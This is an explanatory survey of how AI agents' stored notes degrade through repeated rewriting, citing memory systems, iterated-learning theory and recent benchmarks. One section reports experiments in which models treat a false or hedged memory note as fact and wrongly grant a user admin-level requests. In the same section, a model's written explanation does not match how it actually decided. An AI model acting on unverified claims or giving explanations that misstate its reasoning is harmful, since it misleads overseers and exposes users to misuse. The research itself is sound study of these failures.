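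This method could repair some of the damage to the customer's note, but only when the agent notices that something is missing. If someone asked why she preferred email, the agent would find no answer in "Email only" and could recover the night shifts from her first message. But if someone asked how to contact her, the note would look complete despite being wrong. The agent would have no reason to check the original, and the van would still be waiting outside her door.

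*ZenBrain* (2026) borrows the idea that prediction error makes a memory changeable. When new content arrives, the software measures how far it differs from the stored memory and uses the result to choose how to update it. The measure is the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the share of their combined content that two items have in common:

distance = 1 − (shared items ÷ all distinct items)

If the items are words, "She is working nights" and "She is not working nights" share four of five distinct words, so the distance is only 0.2. A harmless paraphrase with few words in common would score much higher. The design calls for adding 0.2 for contradictions, but by the paper's own account nothing in the software triggers this. The thresholds meant to protect stable memories from casual overwriting don't work either, and the function for undoing a change restores nothing. A system's use of the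 word "reconsolidation" is therefore poor evidence of what it does to its notes.

MEMOIR makes a smaller change, which can be explained without the term "reconsolidation." After each question, it updates an importance score and a count that affect later searches. The update happens only after the retrieval and the answer are complete, so it can't improve the answer to that same question.

### How often reading leads to rewriting

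These systems combine triggers and operations in different ways:

| System | What sets off an update | What changes | Can old wording be lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, cumulative | Each answered problem | The whole document | Yes |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, retrieval | Each new problem, before the answer | The whole document | Yes, though past problems and answers remain |
| ACE | A finished task | New bullets and counters | Only through merging or pruning |
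| Mem0, 2025 | New messages | One memory at a time; the summary on a schedule | Yes |
| Mem0, since April 2026 | New messages | New memories only | No |
| | Reading a memory | Search ranking | No |
| A-MEM | A new note | Links, and neighbours' descriptions and tags | Yes, in descriptions and tags |
| Letta | The model's own choice | Whatever the model moves or writes | Depends on the model |
| REALM | New information | New or merged memories, and links | Yes, in a merge |
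| | Each retrieval | Links | No |
| HiMem | A question the notes can't answer | Missing facts added to the notes | Possibly, if facts conflict |
| MEMOIR | Each retrieval | Importance scores and counts | No |

Only Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites its text every time it uses its notes, and the model then also has a new problem or answer to take into account. None of the others has the shop agent's rule of rewriting a line just because it has read it. When reading alone triggers a change, it usually changes links or rankings. Nobody seems to have counted how common each design is among agents in everyday use, and published systems may not be typical of what companies run privately.

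Reading and rewriting still often occur together, because a system usually has to load an old note before updating it. Old notes can also influence new ones without being changed. Song and colleagues describe a system called Nemori that uses its existing knowledge to predict what a new episode will contain, and adds to its general knowledge only what it failed to predict. If the existing knowledge is slightly wrong, the system may wrongly treat a detail as already known and not save it.

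An experiment could show whether reading a note makes it easier to change later. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) proposes a "reconsolidation window" test in which an agent recalls an old memory before it receives new evidence. A researcher could compare that agent with an identical one that receives the same evidence without recalling the memory first. There is little reason to expect a difference in most of these systems, since reading a note doesn't change its text. Mem0 might be an exception if it were more likely to retrieve a memory it had recently read.

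Even if an agent never overwrites its notes, reading them can lead it to store altered copies. Mem0 now saves the agent's own statements as memories with the same weight as the user's. This is useful when the agent has booked a flight and nobody else has mentioned the date. But suppose the shop's agent reads that the customer "prefers email for now" and tells her, "I'll stick to email, since that's what you prefer." If the system saves that remark, the store will contain both her original preference and a version without "for now", and the two may look like separate pieces of evidence. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* investigates the risk that repeated processing makes one source look like several. The agent would then be much like the wedding guest, with the original intact and its own later version stored beside it.

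## How errors add up when a text is rewritten many times

One careless edit to a note usually does little harm. But if the agent works from the edited version next time, it can't recover what the edit lost, and it may add more mistakes. Two simple models show how quickly this could spoil a note. One counts the facts that disappear, and the other tracks which way the meaning shifts.

### Losing a constant share

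Suppose each rewrite keeps a share *r* of the facts in a note and loses the rest for good. After *n* rewrites, the share left is:

share left = *r*ⁿ

| Kept at each rewrite | Left after 10 | Left after 20 | Left after 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 1% |

A model that keeps 95% of the facts in each edit would lose nearly two-thirds of them over 20 edits. Someone who checked only one edit might be satisfied with that model.

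The formula assumes that every fact is equally fragile, which is unlikely. A name probably survives better than a qualifier such as "for now". Suppose half the facts in a note have a 99% chance of surviving each rewrite and the other half have an 80% chance. The first rewrite keeps 89.5% of the facts on average. If that rate stayed constant, 33% would be left after ten rewrites, but 51% are left on average because the fragile facts disappear early and most of the remaining ones are durable. Losses can therefore slow down even if the model becomes no more careful, though the lost facts may include important ones, such as the furniture shop customer's night shifts.

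### Drifting in one direction

A rewrite can also change what a note means without removing anything. Suppose another customer likes firm sofas, at 3 on a scale where 10 is the softest, and the model takes 7 to be typical. The agent records her preference in words, so the numbers stand for what a reader would understand from the note. If each rewrite moves the meaning a tenth of the way towards 7, then after *n* rewrites it stands at:

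*x*ₙ = 7 − 4 × 0.9ⁿ

The note is at 3.4 after one rewrite, 5.6 after ten and 6.5 after twenty. By then the agent would be recommending soft sofas, although no single rewrite moved the note by more than 0.4. A note that started at 10 would also drift towards 7, so notes about different customers would gradually become indistinguishable.

Random errors do less damage than a steady pull because some of them cancel out. If each rewrite moved the note 0.4 points in a random direction, it would typically end up about 1.8 points from the truth after twenty rewrites, compared with 3.5 points under the steady pull.

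If the agent instead rewrote the note from the customer's own words each time, the result would be 3.4 on the twentieth rewrite, just as on the first. The model would be as biased as before, but its bias would affect each version only once.

### Chains that end up at the reader's assumptions

A pull towards the typical can come from sensible reading. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed chains in which each learner hears some sentences, guesses the language behind them, and produces new sentences for the next learner. Researchers call this iterated learning. Each learner has a prior, which is the probability it gives to each possible language before hearing anything, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

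P(language | sentences) ∝ P(sentences | language) × P(language)

Suppose each learner then picks a language at random with these updated probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the chain converges on the prior. As the chain grows, the chance that the latest learner speaks a given language approaches that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner heard.

The same reasoning can apply to a note. Suppose a customer wants email only temporarily, but the model assumes that 80% of such preferences are permanent. Whenever someone writes the note, the wording matches what they mean 90% of the time. A note worded as temporary might therefore be a slip, and Bayes' rule gives a 31% chance that the preference is really permanent. If the model picks its interpretation with that probability and rewrites the note to match, the chance that it takes her preference as permanent changes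 like this:

| What the customer meant | After 1 reading | After 5 readings | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 37% | 77% | 80% |
| Permanent | 91% | 81% | 80% |

After five readings, the note contains almost no information about what she wanted, because her words entered the chain only once and the model applied its own assumption at every reading. Using that assumption is reasonable in any single reading, but at the next one the model treats the result as fresh evidence and applies the same assumption again.

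The outcome changes if learners always choose the most probable answer. In this example, the model would interpret every note as written, so only wording errors could change it. But with a prior that more than 90% of preferences are permanent, the model would interpret every note as describing a permanent preference from the start. Griffiths and Kalish found that chains of such learners still tend to favour what the prior favours. However, the result also depends on how noisy the messages are, and many different priors can lead to the same result.

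The proof assumes that all the learners share one prior, know how the sentences were produced, and receive only what the previous learner produced. It also assumes that the chain can move from any language to any other. Real agents can break all of these conditions. Different instructions may change a model's prior, and the customer may write again and correct the note. An agent may also copy a line word for word, which stops the drift.

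*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* uses chains of this kind to uncover what language models assume, but notes that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. However, *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites evidence that the drift also occurs in learners that don't use Bayes' rule, because imperfect learning followed by imperfect reproduction may be enough to cause it. The theory is a good reason to look for drift in agents' notes, but it can't predict how fast a particular note will change.

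### Remembering the width of a fish

People also drift towards what they expect. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* describes an experiment in which people learned how one quantity depends on another from the previous person's answers. Within four generations, their answers settled into a straight, rising line, whatever pattern the first person had seen.

*A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction* (Xu and Griffiths, 2010) applied the theory to serial reproduction, in which each person reproduces the previous person's version from memory. Bartlett had used this method with drawings, and in one chain an Egyptian hieroglyph of an owl turned into a cat. Xu and Griffiths used the width of a fish, which is easier to measure.

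Someone who knows how wide such fish usually are should remember a compromise between the width they saw and the average:

remembered width = *k* × width seen + (1 − *k*) × average width

*k* = 1 ÷ (1 + variance of the noise ÷ variance among fish)

The pull towards the average, 1 − *k*, is stronger when perception is noisier or the fish are more alike. It would be 10%, as in the sofa example, if the noise variance were one-ninth of the variance among fish. Over a chain, the average answer follows the same curve as the sofa note, although individual answers scatter around it.

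Xu and Griffiths report that the predictions held in four experiments, both in chains of several people and in chains of one person's successive answers. They also point out that the bias can make a single memory more accurate. A fish that looked unusually wide was probably a little narrower than it seemed. Moving the estimate towards the average therefore usually brings it closer to the truth, but repeating the adjustment does harm.

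### A hundred translations

Repeated translation more directly tests what language models do to a text. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. They used 150 texts each from collections of book summaries, film scripts and news articles.

One article reported that a lorry driver had been fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After the article had been translated into Thai and back ten times, it reported that a bus had been fined $50,000. After fifty times, it reported that the bus had received $50,000 in compensation and that there had been an explosion.

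Factual accuracy fell roughly five times as fast when news articles were translated through Thai as when they were translated through French. In chains that mixed languages and models, the accuracy score was below 8% after ten rounds and about 4% after a hundred.

Another model calculated this score by splitting each new version into separate claims and checking them against the original. The score therefore measures how much of the new text is true to the original, but it is a poor measure of how much of the original is left. A version that kept one correct sentence and dropped everything else could get full marks. The scores are evidence of false content, but they can't be used to set *r* in the loss model.

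In a smaller experiment that is closer to an agent tidying a note, Mohamed and colleagues asked models to rephrase 30 news articles repeatedly while preserving the full meaning. The wording quickly moved away from the original. Accuracy fell more steadily and was still falling after 100 rounds.

One result from Mohamed and colleagues suggests that this degradation is not inevitable, although they call it that. Language models have a temperature setting, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy in a French chain dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. At the highest setting they tried, it kept falling.

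A likely explanation is that a model with almost no randomness gives the same answer to the same text. Once a translation comes back unchanged, it will stay the same in later rounds, along with any mistakes already in it. Stricter instructions not to add, omit or modify any detail also reduced the damage.

These models were small by current standards, with seven to nine billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The experiments also did not test whether the texts drifted towards content that the models tend to produce. A researcher could test this by starting chains of rewrites from notes with opposite meanings. If the chains ended with similar texts, the model's tendencies would be the probable cause, because random errors would leave the texts scattered.

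### Twenty edits to a working document

Larger models also damage documents they edit repeatedly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models, including leading ones from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Its April 2026 benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of documents from 52 fields, such as accounting, crystallography and music notation.

Every editing task comes with a second task that reverses it. In one example, a model splits a ledger into files by type of expense. In a new session, with no record of the first, it merges the files back into one ledger sorted by date. A perfect model would restore the original ledger, so any difference is an error.

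The researchers ran ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 edits, and scored how closely the result matched the original. They wrote a separate scoring program for each field. For a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not change the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score sharply.

The three best models lost about 25% on average, and the average across all 19 was 50%. The table compares some of the results with what the constant-loss model would predict from the first round trip:

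| Model | Score after one round trip | Predicted after ten | Actual after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72.2% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 55.0% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 55.6% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | under 0.1% | 14.7% |

All 19 models did better than constant loss predicts. Their results on the first round trip also didn't reliably predict how they compared later. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 started almost level but finished 16 points apart, so a test of one or two edits may not predict well how a model will treat a note over several months.

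### Why the losses slowed down

Repetition explains some of the difference. Most sets of documents had fewer than ten editing tasks, so the researchers reused some, and a repeated task does less new damage. In a separate test, GPT 5.4 kept about 87% when it performed the same edit and its reversal ten times, compared with 67% when the edits to the same documents varied.

But the losses slowed before any task was repeated. Each set had at least five tasks, so the first five round trips each used a different task. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7% on the first trip, 4.4% of what was left before the third, and 3.2% of what was left before the fifth.

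The mix of documents probably explains much of this early slowdown, as a mix of fragile and durable facts would. Seventeen of the 19 models could edit Python code with almost no loss, while most did badly with material such as earnings statements. The averages fell more slowly once the fragile documents had been damaged, because those documents had less left to lose and the durable ones were still largely intact.

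Laban and colleagues found that documents usually decayed through occasional large losses rather than many small errors. About 81% of GPT 5.4's losses came from round trips that lowered a document's score by ten points or more, and 45% of its runs never had such a drop. A shop with several hundred customers might therefore find most of its notes accurate and a few badly wrong, and checking a handful could easily miss the bad ones.

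Although the decline had slowed, GPT 5.4's score fell below 60% when the researchers extended the test to 100 edits, and it showed no sign of levelling off.

Weaker and stronger language models damaged the text in different ways. Missing content accounted for at least 70% of the losses with GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only about a quarter with the two Claude models, whose errors were mostly in content that was still there but wrong. These errors are harder to spot because the document stays about the same length. The loss model, which counts missing facts, therefore describes the weaker language models better. The drift model might suit the stronger ones, but nobody has shown that their errors lean in a consistent direction.

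### Tools did not prevent the damage

A model that replaces one line of a file, instead of rewriting the whole file, can't accidentally change the other lines. Laban and colleagues therefore gave four GPT models tools to read files, write files and run code. All four did worse with the tools than without them, by about six points on average. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%.

One reason is that the models often didn't use the tools for small changes. GPT 5.4 used code alone for 45% of its edits and wrote files out directly for 49%. The older GPT 4.1 used code alone for only 10%. Working with tools also meant processing two to five times as much text, which can make models less reliable.

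Small edits had little chance to help, because most of the tasks required the model to reorganise a whole document. The researchers also describe their tools as basic. The result shows that access to editing tools doesn't by itself protect a document. It leaves open whether an agent would do better if its software let it change only one line at a time.

### Edits on instruction and edits to notes

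DELEGATE-52 resembles note-keeping in that each session starts from the last saved version, and the model has no memory of how that version came about. No new information arrives, so the editing must have caused the losses. But the model edits because someone told it to, and the experiment doesn't test whether reading a document would prompt a change.

The documents are also much longer than most notes, at 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process), and the model sees them alongside thousands of tokens of irrelevant material. Both the length and the irrelevant material make the task harder. In a test on five fields without the irrelevant material, GPT 5.4 kept 91% of the content of documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60% of the content of documents of about 10,000. Models might preserve a one-line note even better, although it has fewer other details that could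 reveal a mistake.

Newer models may also do better. GPT 4o scored 14.7% and GPT 5.4 scored 71.5%, though the two versions tested are only 16 months apart. So the losses measured in 2026 are a poor basis for predicting how much a later model would damage its notes.

Note-keeping is harder in another respect, because an agent that condenses its notes has to choose what to leave out before it knows what it will need. "Email only" could be an accurate summary for every message the customer sends before the spring, and the missing words would matter only when her shifts changed. In DELEGATE-52, by contrast, every task is reversible, so the model should never discard anything, and a program can check whether it did.

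## Experiments on agents that keep rewriting their memory

Each time an agent condenses its notes, it has to decide what to leave out. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues had language models turn past problems and their solutions into general lessons, update those lessons up to hundreds of times, and then use them to solve problems.

The main test, ARC-AGI Stream, uses puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows ten pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the model must write a short program that makes the same change. Each puzzle combines one of six rules for choosing shapes, such as "the largest" or "those inside a frame", with one of seven changes to make to them, such as recolouring. Software generates the puzzles, so the researchers know the correct rule for each one and can check whether a lesson is true as well as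 whether it helps.

### Nineteen puzzles the model had already solved

The researchers picked 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any notes. They then gave it the correct solutions and had it write lessons from the same puzzles. In the one-pass condition, the model wrote its lessons from all 19 puzzles at once. In the streamed condition, it saw one puzzle at a time, updated its lessons after each, and went through the set ten times. Finally, it tried the puzzles again with the lessons in view.

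With the streamed lessons, GPT-5.4 solved 10 of the 19 puzzles (52.6%). With the one-pass lessons, it solved all or nearly all of them, even after 50 rounds of refreshing. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the main text gives it as the success rate.) The solutions and instructions were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from updating the lessons piece by piece. This fits the earlier sofa example, in which a biased model does little harm if it always works from the customer's own words.

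When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times, the average was 70.0% with one-pass lessons and 55.8% with streamed lessons. The 14-point gap is too large to explain by chance, given how much the runs varied. But it is much smaller than the original gap, and the one-pass lessons no longer look harmless.

The starting score of 100% probably exaggerates the damage. A model may solve a hard puzzle on one attempt and fail it on the next, so GPT-5.4 may have solved some of the 19 by luck. The researchers also tested a larger set of 33 puzzles, each of which the model could solve at least half the time without notes, with an average of 58.5%. If the set included the original 19 and the model could solve those every time, the average would have been at least 79%.

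The larger set therefore gives a fairer measure of the harm:

| Lessons | Average success | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one round | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

After one round, the average score had barely changed, but the model failed 11 of the puzzles in all ten runs. If it still had an even chance of solving a puzzle, it would fail ten times in a row only about once in a thousand. Since the average was 55.1%, it must have solved the other 22 puzzles about 83% of the time. So the first lessons helped the model on most of the puzzles but hurt it on the other 11. Nine more rounds removed much of the benefit, and the average ended 20 points below the score without notes.

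### Stronger models in charge of their own notes

The lessons might have survived if a more capable agent had looked after them. Zhang and colleagues tested four models in OpenCode, a program for running coding agents, and let each one inspect, revise and delete its notes as it chose. They scored the agents on 50 puzzles:

| Model | No notes | Best score | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
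| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models performed best after 32 to 128 updates to their notes, then got worse. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended up worse than they had been without notes, and GLM 5.2 lost everything it had gained. Claude Sonnet 5 still scored eight points higher than it had without notes.

Measuring the drop from the best score tends to exaggerate the decline a little, because the highest of several noisy scores is likely to include some luck. GPT-5.5's best score was only one puzzle better than its score without notes. The same problem affects a comparison of seven published memory systems, including Mem0, Letta and ACE. Each system fell from its best score in at least one test, but the drop ranged from zero to 50 points, depending on the system, the model and the task.

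A growing set of notes also makes the prompt longer, which could lower a model's accuracy even if the notes were good. To check this, the researchers padded prompts with unrelated puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens. Accuracy fell by less than four points compared with shorter padding, so length alone is unlikely to explain the larger losses.

### Which part of an update does the damage

An update can go wrong in several ways. The model may lose something when it first summarises a puzzle, it may be misled by its old notes while writing new ones, or it may spoil an old note by editing it. Zhang and colleagues separated these by restricting what GPT-5.4 could see and do. It updated its notes after every puzzle, and they tested it on 50 new puzzles after 400 updates:

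| What the model could do | Score |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old notes in place | 43.2% |
| Add notes only, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add notes only, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep raw episodes, with no summaries | 76.6% |

Without any memory it scored 38.6%, so even the rewritten notes helped a little with new puzzles.

When the model could add and delete notes but not edit them, its score rose from 43.2% to 64.0%. This is the cleanest test of rewriting in place, because nothing else changed. When the model could no longer delete notes either, its score fell to 50.0%, which suggests that it was fairly good at choosing which notes to delete but did much more harm when it tried to improve the ones it kept.

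Hiding the old notes raised the score of the add-only version from 50.0% to 70.0%. The model could not change an old note in either case, so seeing the old notes must have led it to write worse new ones. This 20-point effect was almost as large as the 20.8-point effect of rewriting in place, which the paper calls the most damaging single step.

The remaining gap, between 70.0% and 76.6%, may come from the first summary losing code rather than from summarising as such. The raw episodes contained working code. When the researchers gave the model episodes in ordinary language instead, it scored 70.4%, almost the same as with the hidden-notes version.

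These figures are less certain than the ten-run results. The scores for the three restricted versions are all multiples of 2%, as one test on 50 puzzles would produce, and the score for rewriting in place varied by about seven points from run to run. The 6.8-point difference between rewriting and adding with the old notes visible is therefore quite weak evidence that one works better than the other. The differences of about 20 points are harder to explain by run-to-run variation.

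The harm from seeing old notes depended on how often the model updated them. When it processed eight puzzles at a time, it did slightly worse with the old notes hidden (52% against 60% after 100 updates, and 56% against 58% after 200). Zhang and colleagues suggest that old notes both mislead the model and show it where new material belongs. With eight puzzles per update, the model has fewer chances to be misled. Hiding the notes isn't a practical remedy, because the model then can't tell when it is repeating itself. With them hidden, it stored nearly five times as many notes and eventually ran out of room in the context window.

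### How the lessons went wrong

Zhang and colleagues found three faults in the lessons themselves. One was misgrouping, in which the model combined puzzles that followed different rules. For example, a lesson about keeping the shapes inside a frame also included steps for finding a matching shape outside the frame and copying its colour to the centre of the shape inside. Those steps came from two other kinds of puzzle, and no puzzle in the set required all of them.

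GPT-5.4 could tell the six kinds apart when it had enough time. It kept examples of all six when it was free to manage raw episodes as it liked, but only after 568 puzzles. When it had to write lessons after every eight puzzles, it regularly merged different kinds.

In the second fault, interference, a lesson loses the conditions under which it applies and starts to mislead the agent on other tasks. One set of notes from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of simple science experiments, recommended a lighter, a fire or an oven for changing the state of a substance, although many of the tasks required cooling or freezing. Like the shop's note without "for now", the advice sounds as though it always holds.

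The researchers tested interference by giving an agent 15 ScienceWorld tasks one after another. An agent that kept one set of notes covering every task so far finished 203 points behind an agent that wrote fresh notes for each task. A language model graded the notes and judged about five times as many in the shared set to be overgeneralised, and about twenty times as many to be useless.

The third fault was overfitting, in which the notes match the examples too closely. When all the puzzles were of one kind, the agent still solved exact repeats but failed on small variations.

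On the project's web page, Zhang and colleagues illustrate overfitting with notes that GPT-5-mini rewrote 50 times while looking at the same puzzle, in which the task was to recolour the largest object. The first version mentioned "max size". The last mentioned only "the maximum value of a derived per-object numeric attribute", without specifying that the attribute was size. This note seems to have become too vague rather than too narrow, so it is a better example of a lost condition. It is also unusually close to the shop's note, since no new puzzle justified any of the changes.

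A specific but wrong note can stop a model from solving an easy problem, whereas a vague one may only be useless. In one run, the lessons from 19 puzzles shrank over ten rounds to a single recipe for finding a frame, erasing everything outside it and hollowing out the shapes inside. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 a puzzle that only required erasing every shape of one colour. Without notes, it wrote a correct eight-line program that passed all ten test grids. With the recipe, it treated the colour to be erased as a frame, followed the rest of the steps and failed all ten. This may explain how the model went from usually solving a puzzle to never solving it.

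Some errors had no basis in the puzzles. When Zhang and colleagues let GPT-5.4 learn from its failed attempts as well as its successes, it recorded a rule for straightening "glyph-like objects", though none of the puzzles involved such a rule. They traced it to a line that kept appearing in the failed programs and that the model had apparently mistaken for a deliberate step.

### Two hundred rewrites of household advice

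The same pattern appeared in ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household chores. GPT-5.4 wrote ten pieces of advice from 768 successful records. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, then rewrote all of the advice 200 times, considering six more records each time. An agent using the original advice completed 41 of 48 chores. With the advice produced by the 200 rewrites, it completed 22, close to the 19 it completed with no advice.

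After 20 rewrites, the store still included the helpful advice that the agent could cool or clean an object while holding it, without first putting it into the fridge or sink. By the end, that advice had disappeared. Of the 38 notes that remained, 21 began with an instruction to always light objects with the desk lamp, which mattered in only 8 of the 48 chores. Two of the notes were identical.

A weak model did the rewriting here. The result shows that a poor editor can spoil good notes, but not how fast GPT-5.4 would have spoiled its own advice.

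A score attached to a note can hide this kind of change. In ExpeL, another memory system, a model votes for useful rules, and each edit to a rule also counts as a vote. At first, the top rule had 28 votes and gave specific advice for tasks that involve examining one object with another. After 200 updates it had 99 votes, but it now advised the agent to prioritise actions that advance its current subgoal, which the agent would do anyway. Most of those votes belonged to earlier versions of the rule, so the score alone would have made it look like the most reliable rule in the store.

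On the project page, Zhang and colleagues argue that each rewrite moves the notes closer to what the model expects a good lesson to look like, much like the drift that Griffiths and Kalish proved for chains of learners. This would explain why so many notes became bland advice that could fit almost any task. It explains the desk lamp instruction less well, since few people would expect a general guide to housework to dwell on a desk lamp. That instruction looks more like one note that the model kept copying and rephrasing. Researchers could test the idea by starting several agents with very different notes and seeing whether the notes became alike.

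### Losing almost everything in one rewrite

Some stores lost most of their contents in a single step, as some documents did in DELEGATE-52. Zhang and colleagues (a different Zhang) call this "context collapse" and designed ACE to prevent it. They observed it while testing Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps. After 60 updates, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%.

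Without notes the agent scored 63.7%, so losing the notes should have lowered its score by only about three points. The extra drop suggests that the few remaining lines were misleading, though some of the drop could be chance. This is a single case study, so it shows that a collapse can happen but not how often, and it comes from a paper introducing a rival design.

A similar collapse occurred in another ALFWorld run. GPT-5-nano merged 50 notes, with 48,506 characters between them, into one note of 1,960 characters:

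| Model doing the chores | No notes | Before the merge | After the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 15 of 48 | 35 of 48 | 29 of 48 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15 of 48 | 36 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 19 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 24 of 48 |

The merge removed 96% of the text, but the smallest model lost only 30% of the benefit, while the largest lost 72%. The length of a store is therefore a poor guide to its value. The strongest of the three models also lost the most, perhaps because it had been making better use of the details, but this is only a guess based on one run and three models.

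### Keeping the episodes instead

If rewriting causes the damage, the obvious remedy is to rewrite less. Zhang and colleagues compared three rules for handling new puzzles. Under the first, the agent had to turn each batch into lessons and could not keep the raw episodes. Under the second, it could keep, delete or condense episodes. Under the third, it could keep or delete episodes but not condense them.

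When agents could choose whether to condense raw episodes into lessons, they filled their space for episodes and wrote few lessons. Over 400 steps, they generally solved more puzzles than agents forced to write lessons. Agents that could not condense anything did at least as well as those with the choice. When an agent could read only the lessons it had chosen to write, it did no better than with no memory, so nearly all the benefit came from the episodes.

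The ten-run results are less favourable to leaving the choice to the model. These are GPT-5.4's average scores after 400 steps:

| Puzzles per update | Note consolidation forced | Note consolidation optional |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.2% | 49.0% |
| 8 | 47.8% | 39.8% |
| 32 | 59.0% | 55.4% |

Making consolidation optional helped only when the model updated its notes after every puzzle. Seeing 32 puzzles before each update helped more, probably because the model could more easily tell which puzzles belonged together. With these larger batches, scores under forced consolidation did not steadily decline (56.2% after 100 steps and 59.0% after 400), but scores under optional consolidation fell from 58.6% to 55.4%. An agent that has to write lessons might therefore do better to wait until it has plenty of examples, although even the best of these scores was well below the 76.6% from raw episodes.

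The ALFWorld results also favour separate records over merged lessons. With GPT-5.4-mini, agents completed 91% of the chores when they could read a log of every past attempt. They completed 75% with ACE, 69% with a system called Agent Workflow Memory, 57% with Dynamic Cheatsheet, and 52% with no memory. The log held summaries rather than raw episodes, but a model had written each summary separately and never merged or revised them. Summarising each attempt once seems to have preserved most of the useful detail.

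On AppWorld, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher with ACE (74%) than with logs (at most 70%). Zhang and colleagues also accept that an agent can't collect episodes forever, because they would eventually fill any context window. They advise keeping the episodes as evidence and writing general lessons only occasionally, in a separate store that never replaces the episodes.

They also used GEPA, a method that automatically searches for better instructions, to try to rescue notes that had already gone bad. It raised accuracy on the streamed lessons from 47.9% to 66.3%. GEPA's instructions were to treat each lesson as a tentative hint and ignore it if it conflicted with the examples. This worked because every puzzle came with examples that could expose a bad lesson. The shop's agent has no such check, since a customer's new message about her sofa won't reveal that "Email only" is wrong.

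### Hearsay that turns into fact

An agent that can't check a note has to rely on how the note is worded. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon found that Mem0 and LangMem turned hedged remarks about a user's promotion into plain facts. Kwon also tested how much this affects the agent that reads the note later. Five models had to decide whether to grant requests from Alice. Each model saw several wordings of a false statement that she was an administrator.

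When the statement was unqualified ("Alice's clearance is admin"), all five models wrongly granted 81% of her requests. Naming an unverified user as the source clearly changed the results for only one model, and falsely attributing the claim to an official "system of record" made no difference. But when the statement was that Alice was "probably" an admin, the two Claude models granted none of the requests, and the other three granted between 24% and 40%.

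In another test, Alice was an administrator, but the note wrongly gave her a lower status. All three models tested then refused requests they should have granted, so the result was not just a bias towards saying yes.

Some hedges had little effect even when they stayed in memory. Four of the five models treated "reportedly an admin" exactly like a plain fact. GPT-4o-mini's and Llama's explanations for granting requests never included the hedge. Claude Sonnet's explanations described the claim as unverified in 18 of 19 cases, but it granted those requests anyway. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision.

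Kwon tried several remedies. Labeling a confident note "unverified" was unreliable because some models ignored the label. Telling the models not to trust the note stopped the wrong decisions, but they then passed every request to a human, even when the note was correct. Instructing the model that wrote the notes to preserve any doubt in the original remark worked better. It cut wrongly granted requests from 45% to 10% and left well-founded statements as firm as before.

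The most effective remedy was a second source. When three of the models could also consult a staff directory, they made the right decision every time. However, this directory was always correct, and a real one might contain errors.

Kwon is a single independent researcher, and the tests were small, with about a dozen invented cases in most conditions. They show what can happen but not how often it happens in real use. They also cover only the first time a note is written, so repeated rewriting did not cause the lost hedges.

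Rewriting the note later might strengthen the claim further. Lam and colleagues give an invented example in which a mild preference grows stronger with each rewrite until the agent acts against what the user wanted. They propose to measure such drift as the distance between the embeddings of the note and a trusted record, where an embedding is a list of numbers that represents meaning. This measure could miss the changes that matter most here, such as the loss of "for now", because Kwon found that adding a hedge to a sentence moved its embedding less than adding a "not" did.

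### Rewriting more often is not the same as reading more often

None of these experiments varied how often an agent read a note while holding the amount of rewriting constant. In the streamed tests, the model normally read its old notes to update them, so each extra rewrite also meant another reading. The damage could in principle come from the reading or the rewriting.

The version with hidden notes comes closest to separating the two. It showed that reading old notes can spoil new ones, at least when updates are frequent, even if the old notes never change. But the model read them to write more notes, which an agent answering a customer doesn't have to do.

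After the first round, GPT-5.4 had already seen all 19 puzzles and their solutions, and later rounds only repeated them, so new information can't have caused the damage in those rounds. The model also had a correct solution available at every update, an advantage the shop's agent lacks.

Song and colleagues made retrieval trigger changes only to the links between memories, so their result can't show what would happen to the memories' wording.

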